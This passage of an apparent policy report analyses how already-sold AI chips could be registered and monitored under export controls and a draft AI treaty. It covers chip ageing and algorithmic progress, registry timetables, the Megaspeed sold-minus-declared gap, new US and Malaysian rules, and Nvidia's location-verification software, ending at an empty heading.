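Resale also makes chips harder for regulators to track. While an H100 is profitable, it is probably in the data centre of a large company that a government can find. Once sold, it may pass through several dealers to owners whom no one has listed. High rents in 2026 have delayed resale of Hopper chips, giving regulators more time to record them while they are still with their first owners.

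### A shrinking share

Existing chips can keep working and earning money but matter less as the world adds new ones. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier, and its results were similar to the Institute for Progress's. For the five designs it could assess from the V100 onwards, the median time from release to the last frontier training run was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips remain useful for smaller models for longer, and one design was used 6.5 years after its release to train a model that Epoch AI counts as notable.

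To project an old stock's share of the world's computing power one year ahead, multiply its current share by the fraction of chips that survive the year, then divide by the growth in the world total. With 90% survival and the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI recently measured, the share shrinks to about 35% of its previous level each year. Smuggled chips totaling 660,000 H100e made up about 3.3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. After five years at those rates, the surviving 390,000 H100e would make up 0.016%.

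The world probably can't sustain that growth for five years, since its stock would exceed two billion H100e. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the smuggled chips' share would still fall to about 0.26%. Under almost any forecast, the chips already smuggled will become a very small part of the world's stock.

### Algorithmic progress

The threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use comes from work published in 2024. Newer estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. That same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the FLOP that later developers need to match an existing model, at 16- to 60-fold.

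Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy published methods, avoid the leader's mistakes and train on text written by stronger models. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with about 86 times fewer FLOP, which is faster than even the Institute's range. But a single pair of models can be misleading, because a company with as many chips as xAI has little reason to economise on compute.

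The right rate depends on what the holder of old chips is trying to do. The higher estimates apply to someone who wants to match a model that others trained a year ago. The threefold rate is a safer guide for someone who wants a system more capable than any in existence, because they would have to find new methods. Both need access to the methods, so a hidden project would benefit less if developers stopped publishing them or a treaty restricted research.

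It is also uncertain how much small training runs benefit from these gains. Developers with thousands of chips made most of the measured improvements, and some of their methods may work only at that scale. The training runs of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 were small enough for one or two thousand chips, which is good evidence that the gains carry over to clusters of that size. These runs are weak evidence that the gains also reach an owner with 16 H100s, who could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year and lacks the memory for the largest models.

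### A model of an ageing stock

A simple formula combines wear with algorithmic progress:

effective stock after t years = starting stock × (survival rate × algorithmic factor)ᵗ

The effective stock is the number of chips needed, using the starting year's methods, to match what the surviving chips can do with newer methods. The algorithmic factor is 3 if the required FLOP falls to a third each year, and 1 if there is no progress. The table gives the effective stock as a multiple of the starting stock, assuming 90% of chips survive each year.

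| Algorithmic progress per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 20 | 143 |
| 6-fold | 5.4 | 157 | 4,600 |
| 16-fold | 14 | 3,000 | 620,000 |

The last row shows what the formula gives, but it is not a forecast. No one has observed a 16-fold rate for five years in a row, and it would let 1,000 H100s do what 620 million do now. With present methods, 1,000 H100s would need 16 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Even at the 3-fold rate, the 590 still working in five years would need only about 40 days to train an equally capable model, provided it fitted in their memory.

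The survival rate matters much less than algorithmic progress, because progress of only 11% a year makes up for losing a tenth of the chips each year. Even if half of the chips failed every year, which is far worse than any measurement above, threefold annual progress would still increase the effective stock to 7.6 times its starting size in five years. Only an abrupt end to the chips' working lives would change this. If every chip died within three years, as the Google architect supposed, there would be none left to run better algorithms. The old V100s, the Titan records and the A100s still on the market are evidence against that.

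Suppose instead that only half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, carries over to small runs. The factor is then the square root of 3, about 1.7, and after five years the effective stock is nine times as large rather than 143 times. Changing this assumption affects the forecast far more than any reasonable change to the survival rate, so a designer wanting a better forecast should study small training runs before studying chip failures.

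The draft treaty's limits become less strict at the same pace. Scher and colleagues accept that the minimum cluster size inspectors monitor would have to fall threefold each year to hold AI capability constant. It would fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By then the rule would have to cover single chips, and according to the table, wear would not help the regime in the meantime.

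Ageing works in a regime's favour only if the algorithmic factor is close to 1, which restricting research would achieve, and even then it works slowly. If 90% of chips survive each year, a stock halves in about six and a half years, and the 660,000 smuggled H100e would take 62 years to fall below 1,000. At 98%, the rate the best-cooled chips on Titan achieved, halving takes 34 years. Chips probably fail faster as they get very old, so the later parts of these projections are too long, but a regime that waited for the uncontrolled stock to wear out would still need decades.

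Like the formula for training time, this one leaves out memory and the links between chips. Old chips have less of both, and better algorithms don't improve either. The effective stock is therefore an upper limit on what the surviving chips could do.

### Whether share or absolute number matters

Scher and colleagues point to the absolute number of unmonitored chips in response to the objection that new chips will soon swamp the old ones. Both positions fit the projections, since the smuggled stock's share could fall to one part in 6,000 while its effective size grew 143-fold. Whether a regime should focus on share or absolute size depends on the threat it is meant to prevent.

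Share of computing power is the better measure when the danger is that a rival will pull ahead, because countries competing to train the strongest model care about their computing power relative to each other's. The share held in old chips falls quickly. A developer with all 660,000 smuggled H100e would need about 44 days to complete a leading training run of mid-2026. If the size of such runs kept growing fivefold a year, the chips still working in mid-2031 would need more than 600 years to complete a leading run of that time. Better algorithms would not close the gap, because the leaders would have them too. A government that wants only to keep its lead can therefore largely ignore old chips.

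The absolute amount of compute is the better measure when models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is as dangerous in a world with two billion H100e as in one with 20 million, unless the extra chips help defend against pathogens. The absolute amount is also the better measure under the total ban on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to enforce. New chips would sit in monitored buildings and do permitted work, so they wouldn't make a secret training run elsewhere any less likely to succeed.

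Some threats depend on both the number of chips an attacker has and the attacker's share of all chips. When attackers use AI to break into computers, defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, so it helps if defenders have more chips. But many organisations patch their systems late or never, and an attacker with a few servers can break into those systems however many chips defenders own elsewhere. Large-scale propaganda depends more on share, because it competes for attention with everything else that people and machines produce.

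| Threat | Measure that matters | Change in five years (90% survival, 3-fold progress, 2.6-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes the leaders | Share of the world total | Falls to 0.5% of its starting value |
| A hidden project trains a model of fixed danger | Effective stock | Grows 143-fold |
| Someone runs a dangerous model that is already public | Surviving chips with enough memory | Falls to 59% |
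| Attackers and defenders both use AI | Share for well-defended targets, effective stock for the rest | Depends on the target |

The third row probably overstates the loss, because better models could make each remaining copy more capable and cheaper to run.

Scher and colleagues' reply is right for their own aim, but the objection still matters somewhat in practice for deciding which chips to deal with first. The world probably added about 33 million H100e in 2026. If smugglers took 2% of that, they would match the entire stock smuggled in previous years. If a regime spent its first year searching for old chips while smuggling continued at that rate, there would be more unmonitored chips at the end of the year than at the start, unless the regime had found every old one.

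## Registering chips that have already been sold

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips into his country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia had required permits to re-export such chips since 2025, but officials can't catch an unpermitted shipment of chips they don't know are in the country. A chip registry would give them that information, but for chips already sold, somebody has to reconstruct the records years after the sale.

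### What an entry must hold

Under the draft treaty, each state would send a register of its clusters above 16 H100e to an international technical body within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues want each entry to give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the links between the chips. The links help determine what counts as one cluster. Three servers with eight H100s each are below the limit separately but above it if they are in the same building.

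Serial numbers are the most useful field, because counts alone are easy to fake. An operator missing 1,000 chips could move 1,000 from a site inspectors visited on Monday to one they planned to visit on Thursday, and both visits would give the right total. Tom's Hardware mentions smuggling schemes in which companies took the chips out of servers after an inspection. Inspectors could catch both tricks if they had recorded the chips' serial numbers as well as those on the server cases.

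The draft's list doesn't include the chips' owner or the customers who use them. A treaty that limits training can work without this information if inspectors watch the chips directly. Export controls on China depend on who uses the chips, so a registry that supported them would need to record both the owner and the customers.

Registry entries also have to stay accurate. Owners would give 14 days' notice of any planned move and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not report 500 working chips as scrap and then sell them.

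### Where the information comes from

Most of the entries in a registry would come from owners' declarations. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power already keep detailed server records to calculate depreciation. Declarations from owners with something to hide are much less reliable, so a registrar needs other records to check them against.

Sales records are the obvious thing to check registrations against, because few companies sell AI chips or the servers that contain them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. But a sales record names the first buyer, who may have lied. In the Hao Global smuggling case, a buyer initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that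 it had treated this as an ordinary sale inside the United States, and that the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork.

Serial numbers can connect a chip found in an unexpected place to its seller. In November 2026 a Shanghai company offered a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan, and the loan filings included the rack's serial number. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte refused to name the buyer. A government with the power to demand sales records could have got the name.

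Customs records show which company brought chips into a country and when. They don't cover chips that never cross a border, and they often describe goods too vaguely to identify the AI chips.

Electricity use reveals big sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling, a cluster of 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts. Scher and colleagues say sites of this size usually have their own substations, which satellites can see. A cluster of 1,000 draws 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and a cluster of 100 would hardly stand out in an office building.

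Power use is a poor way to count chips, even at a known site. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware) notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. With the same overhead for both, 14 megawatts could supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 75% more computing power in total.

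Inspections show which chips are in a building, but they can't rule out chips in buildings that inspectors didn't visit. Inspectors therefore have to use the other records to decide where to go.

### The draft treaty's timetable

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. Authorities would find and start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100e on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100 and above 16 within two years. They would not look for single chips.

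Day 1 is feasible only because states would do most of the work before the treaty took effect. They would have tracked clusters above 1,000 H100e on their own territory, and their intelligence agencies would have looked for the other side's clusters. On Day 1, all owners of clusters above 16 H100e would have to report them. National officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from taking chips out, while the sites kept running.

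Over the next nine days, officials would go through server makers' sales records and interview people who build and maintain data centres. Foreign inspectors would visit places with unusually high electricity use, such as aluminium smelters, to check for secret data centres. By day 100 the search would reach start-ups and research organisations. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. After that, national officials would look for clusters of 16 to 100, and foreign inspectors would concentrate on secret state projects.

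The draft gives conflicting deadlines for the last stage, in which states declare all clusters above 16 H100e. The treaty text gives them 120 days, but the timetable appendix gives them two years.

The timetable covers most chips within days but leaves most clusters until last, because cluster sizes are very unequal. Scher and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which most clusters are small and a few huge ones hold most of the chips. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a world with about 20 million H100e.

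| Cluster size, H100e | Number of clusters | Average size | Share of clusters | Share of computing power | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 300 | 50,000 | 2% | 77% | Day 1 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7% | 15% | Day 10 |
| 100–1,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 26% | 6% | Day 100 |
| 16–100 | 10,000 | 40 | 65% | 2% | Year 2 |

In this example, officials who visited 1,300 sites in ten days would have registered 92% of the computing power. They would still have to find 14,000 clusters, which together held 1.6 million H100e.

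There may be more small clusters than Scher and colleagues estimate, which would make registration harder. They fitted their distribution to data on AI supercomputers, and small clusters are less likely to appear in such data. Epoch AI had located only a minority of the world's stock of AI chips by early 2026, so the first row of the table depends on the big owners handing over a list of addresses. American cloud companies would probably do that if the law required it, but a state hiding a site from its treaty partners would not.

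The deadlines also leave room for cheating. Each one roughly matches the time that the smallest cluster in its class would need to reach the draft's training ceiling, which is 12 days for 1,000 H100s and 117 days for 100. An owner who failed to report 1,000 chips and started training on day 1 would therefore run out of time, but larger clusters in the same class would finish before the deadline. An owner of 9,000 chips would need only 1.3 days of the ten allowed, and an owner of 99 could complete six prohibited runs of 118 days each in the two years allowed. The 120-day deadline would close most of the gap for clusters below 100 chips if officials could meet it, but the drafters' doubts about finding such clusters suggest that they couldn't.

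### Which methods work at which size

For each cluster size, Scher and colleagues rate the methods of finding chips, separately for a government searching its own territory and for foreign inspectors checking that government. The table gives most of their ratings, which are judgements that nobody has yet tested on chips.

| Method | Government at home | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations | Very useful at all sizes down to 16 | Very useful at all sizes down to 16 |
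| Sales records | Very useful down to 1,000, some use down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100, some use at 16 | Very useful down to 100, some use at 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000, some use at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000, some use at 1,000 |
| Electricity use | Some use from 10,000 | Very useful from 10,000 |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful down to 100, some use at 16 | Some use at all sizes |
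| Whistleblowers | Some use at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Watching the black market | Some use at 1,000, very useful at 100 and 16 | Very useful from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | No use |

Sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100e can't be identified from the building, so officials have to find the chips through ordinary police work, such as questioning technicians, posing as buyers and tracking second-hand sales. Foreign inspectors can do little of this, since no state would let another run sting operations on its territory, so they depend more on whistleblowers. The treaty's drafters expect many whistleblowers because they think states would sign only if fear of AI were already widespread. This expectation is plausible for company staff but less so for engineers in a secret military project, who have a lot to lose.

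The ratings for sales records look too generous. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Sales records do show that a chip left the factory, but the Lenovo sale shows how quickly they can become inaccurate, and smuggled chips may pass through several more hands. For Huawei chips, the seller's records are in China, the country whose honesty the inspectors are trying to check.

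### Sold minus declared

A registrar can test a set of declarations with one subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips certified as scrapped

The number of missing chips is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. If the world total were 20 million H100e and the sales figure were 1% too high, 200,000 H100e would appear to be missing when none were. If the figure were 1% too low, it would hide 200,000 missing H100e, enough for 200 clusters of 1,000. Outside estimates of sales are far too rough for this. The registrar needs the sellers' own records and has to do the subtraction for each owner, using serial numbers, so that errors in one place don't hide a theft in another.

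Failed chips are also hard to account for. If 5% of an operator's chips failed each year, about 14,000 of the 100,000 chips it bought three years ago would now be dead. The draft treaty would require certificates for chips scrapped after it took effect, but chips scrapped earlier have none. An operator who had sent 14,000 chips to a recycler would therefore look the same as one who had sold them to a smuggler.

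Nuclear accountants have the same problem with plutonium. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium that the government had made or acquired since the 1940s, 111.4 tonnes. The account came out 2.8 tonnes short, enough for hundreds of bombs. The department blamed mostly measurement errors and poor early records, and there is no evidence that anybody stole a large amount. If a chip registry started before the records got that old, it could do considerably better, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium sticks to pipes and gets lost in waste.

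### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, shows how the subtraction works with poor data. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the number in its data centres about 50,000 lower, or roughly 86,000. Nobody has certified any as scrapped, so the sum is:

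136,000 − 86,000 − 0 = 50,000 unaccounted chips

The 50,000 missing chips are 37% of everything the company imported, far too many for breakdowns to explain in under three years. But this doesn't prove that they went to China. The 86,000 is an outside estimate of the chips in known data centres, not an inventory. Chips in a warehouse, at an undisclosed site or waiting for a building to be finished would all count as missing, as would chips that the company had resold inside Malaysia.

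No public evidence shows where the missing chips went. Johari said in mid-November that he had seen no documents showing re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Reuters obtained records of 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, but they don't show hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

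This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Johari's ministry admitted two weeks later that it didn't know who was importing the chips. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November over possible diversion. The company denies wrongdoing.

A registrar could also easily start from the wrong figure in the Reuters records. The contracts in them total $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports. That total includes customer deposits, loans and changes to earlier deals, so it doesn't measure hardware delivered. A registrar who used it as the figure for chips sold would see a large gap that might not exist.

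Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory, but it did not disclose how many chips it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An inventory with serial numbers would be far more useful than a total. If it located 120,000 of the chips that the company imported, 16,000 would remain unaccounted for, and their serial numbers would form a list of missing chips that lenders, repair shops and inspectors could check against. The loan filing in Shanghai shows that such numbers do turn up.

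### Laws that reach installed chips

Two governments have started to demand information about AI chips already in use, though neither is building a full registry. The US rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 works through licences. Its new section 744.24 covers data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

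Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total processing performance of 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s or 300 B200s. Sites that share workloads count together toward the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in about 15 days. The threshold is 47 times the draft's limit for unregistered clusters.

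The rule covers already installed chips in two cases. According to National Law Review (2026), an operator who starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The stated penalty for those that don't, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that they may face "future export restrictions". This threatens operators who plan to buy more Nvidia chips much more than those who already have enough.

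The rule also requires suppliers to ask, before shipping, whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to Chinese or other restricted companies, and to keep records of the answers. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Much of the information will therefore be in company files, where BIS can ask for it, and not in a government database.

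The only regular reports are the ones sellers send to BIS each month. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the sellers report each transaction. The reports name the parties, the product, the quantity and the destination. National Law Review's list of the required details doesn't include serial numbers. The reports would cover chips that American cloud companies add in those five countries from now on, but not chips delivered earlier.

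BIS also claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. These assertions may discourage the openness that the rule needs, because an operator who applies for a licence could be handing over evidence of three years of violations. Registrars would be more likely to get truthful first declarations if they promised not to use them to punish past conduct.

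A court could also strike the rule down. According to WilmerHale, BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

Malaysia's plan is closer to a registry. Johari said on 12 November that a law would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations and electricity use, and how many AI chips they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects are operating. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without those details and inspections, Malaysia would know how many chips came in but would struggle to tell whether they were still there.

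The plan has since narrowed, and the duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The duty leaves out Huawei chips, which matters little for US export policy but would be a large omission in a treaty that limited training.

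According to an analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB, the ministry has so little customer data because operators had never had to disclose it and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Some operators rent out only the building and the power, so they may not know who uses the chips inside. A registration law would have to override the confidentiality agreements and place the duty to register on the chips' owner or tenant as well as on the landlord.

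Neither law would count most of the chips in American data centres.

### How earlier declarations held up

Arms treaties usually begin with declarations. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty and checked them with hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 former production sites. Large missiles and chemical plants are easier to find than chips, but states have also declared stocks of material that could fit in a small building, which are a closer comparison.

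South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors spent about two years comparing the inventory with the operating records of the country's uranium enrichment plants. They found no sign that it was incomplete, although the government did not tell them until 1993 that it had built six bombs and taken them apart before joining the treaty. The check worked because South Africa had kept its production records and let inspectors see them. For chips, the nearest equivalents are factory and sales records.

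In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors soon found that this was false. They took samples at the site, and the radioactive decay in them indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. The IAEA asked to see two sites that it thought held the waste. North Korea refused and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors never learned how much plutonium it had left undeclared.

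Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients in 2013. International teams oversaw the removal and destruction of the declared stockpile, but this did nothing about any weapons Syria had left out. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times. International investigators later concluded that the government had used sarin in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, more than three years after it had supposedly given up the weapon.

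Governments can also leave things out of a declaration by accident. Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not find 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, left in a bunker from the communist era until 2002.

Chip inspectors would have one advantage over these inspectors, because private companies made and sold nearly all the chips and those companies' records exist outside the declaring state. But they would have more trouble establishing past use. The IAEA caught North Korea because plutonium carries a physical record of when it was separated, and a chip carries no comparable record of the models it has trained. If an owner hid a cluster, used it and then declared it late, inspectors would probably have to learn about the training from the people who did it.

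## Controlling sold chips through software updates and added hardware

An owner can register 1,000 chips and ship them abroad the next day, and the registry will be wrong until somebody reports the move or an inspector visits. Regulators would notice much sooner if they could verify the chips' location remotely. For chips already sold, the owner would have to install an update or inspectors would have to fit extra equipment on site.

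### What a maker can still change

Chip makers keep some influence over a chip after selling it, because the buyer depends on them for firmware, drivers, repairs and the next generation of chips. Nvidia's chips accept new firmware only if it carries Nvidia's digital signature, so nobody else can easily add a control to them. But the owner installs the firmware and can keep the old version.

Some companies offer operating licences that let them remotely switch off some of a chip's features, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Nvidia says its AI chips have nothing like this. In August 2025 it rejected calls for a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely, because hackers could use it too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia later denied that it or anyone else could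 remotely disable one of its chips, in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

Nvidia's objection is strong against a secret shutdown command, since whoever stole the command could stop data centres around the world. It is weaker against the offline licence that CNAS describes, which would let a chip do a fixed amount of work, then slow it down or stop it until the owner obtained a new licence. Nobody could order the chip to stop early. A licence for 10²⁰ FLOP would last a busy H100 about 28 hours, so before the licences ran out, a thief with 1,000 chips could perform at most 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's training ceiling.

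The office that issued the licences would still have power over data centres in other countries, and many governments would refuse to accept that. Offline licences are also poorly suited to chips already sold, because few owners would install an update whose main effect was to make their chips stop working.

### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification asks much less of owners. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares several methods and finds signal delay the most promising. A check would work like this:

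1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which the maker has on file, and records how long the reply took.
4. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Half the delay multiplied by that speed therefore gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

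Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, should pass. Over a bad connection, though, the same chip might take 30 milliseconds to reply. The limit would then be 4,500 kilometres, which includes much of China, so the check could not show that the chip was outside the country. Verifiers need servers close to the chips, and they should repeat the check and use the fastest reply.

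Locating a chip by timing its replies to a server works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that a chip had not crossed into China. Ordinary internet equipment may be too slow for that.

The check works only if the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the key the main security problem. CNAS adds that makers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. A capable state that has the chips could therefore probably defeat the check, but a smuggler who trades a few hundred servers may lack the skill. This makes location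 verification more useful for enforcing export controls than for enforcing a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was building software of this kind. A Reuters report, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, described an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services do. Nvidia presented it as a tool for managing data centres.

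The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data on the chips' temperature, faults and use to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia offers the product free and has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The program can read data from the server but can't change the server's settings.

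| Chip generation | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, 2020) | No | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | Yes | Yes |

Attestation checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The chip signs a record of its state, and Nvidia compares the record with the expected values. Without attestation, Nvidia has to rely more on the honesty of whoever runs the server. More than half of the chips that Jensen Huang counted by October 2025 were Hoppers, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest.

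In December 2025, Nvidia was still examining options for Ampere chips. The released version of its monitoring software does not support them, so it can't monitor the A100s that China imported legally. Huawei and Google would have to write their own software for their chips. CNAS says that AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, already sell chips with many of the features needed.

### Owners who decline

The main weakness of an optional update is that owners can decline it. Jacobs concludes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence is therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. By the end of November 2026, it covered a little over 100,000 chips, about 1.4% of the number Huang had counted a year earlier. Owners of smuggled chips have the most to lose by installing it, so it mostly covers chips that inspectors were not worried about.

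Wide adoption of the software would still help, because investigators could concentrate on the chips that didn't respond. Suppose Nvidia has sold a million chips abroad and smugglers have taken 30,000 of them, the 3% share that Epoch AI estimates for the world stock. If no smuggler installs the software, the number of chips left to investigate depends on how many of the other owners install it.

| Share of legitimate chips enrolled | Chips that don't respond | Share of those that are smuggled |
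|---|---|---|
| 50% | 515,000 | 6% |
| 90% | 127,000 | 24% |
| 99% | 39,700 | 76% |

Investigators would learn very little from enrolling the first half of the legitimate chips and would get most of the useful information from enrolling the last tenth. Even with all the legitimate chips enrolled, they would know only which chips were missing. To trace one, they would have to look up its first buyer in the sales records and work forward from there.

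Location checks also don't show who is using a chip (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips is more than twice its estimate for smuggled ones, so even perfect location data would miss the larger problem for US export policy.

### Inducements to accept an update

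A maker could put the location check in the same update as its security fixes. Cloud companies would probably accept, but the owner of a hidden cluster could skip the update and go without the fixes. Bundling could also leave honest owners exposed to hackers if they distrusted the update and skipped it. In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and it could tell Chinese companies to refuse the update.

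Repairs and spare parts give makers more influence over legitimate operators. If 100 of an operator's 1,000 H100s failed in a year and Nvidia refused to replace them, the operator could lose up to $2.4 million a year in rent, at the October 2026 average of $2.74 per chip per hour. Most companies would install a free program to avoid that loss. Smugglers' customers already do without Nvidia's repairs, and losing that service matters less to any owner whose warranty has expired.

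Access to future chips is the strongest inducement, and Nvidia has begun to use it. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to new chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. The requirement is meant to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia also plans to keep checking chips in person.

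TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would check locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia announced no penalty for refusing. The announcement also left unclear whether a neocloud must enrol the chips it already has or only new ones, which is the most important detail for the existing stock.

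Visits to customers' sites can also miss chips. Huang said in November that Nvidia had counted every one of its chips in Megaspeed's deployments. That could be true even if 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed imported were missing, because the count would leave out any that were never installed.

A halt in deliveries showed how much buyers depend on future supply. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia told server makers in November to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new US rules on renting. The disruption led some bankers to stop issuing about $500 million in credit for a Singaporean cloud company's project.

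If the world's computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a cloud company that keeps pace will buy 1.5 times as much computing power next year as it now owns. If Nvidia made enrolling old chips a condition of selling new ones, the company would have good reason to comply. A company that had secretly sold some chips to smugglers would have to reveal the shortfall or stop growing. But the condition would not affect a hidden project that already had its 1,000 chips and didn't plan to buy more.

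### The Chip Security Act

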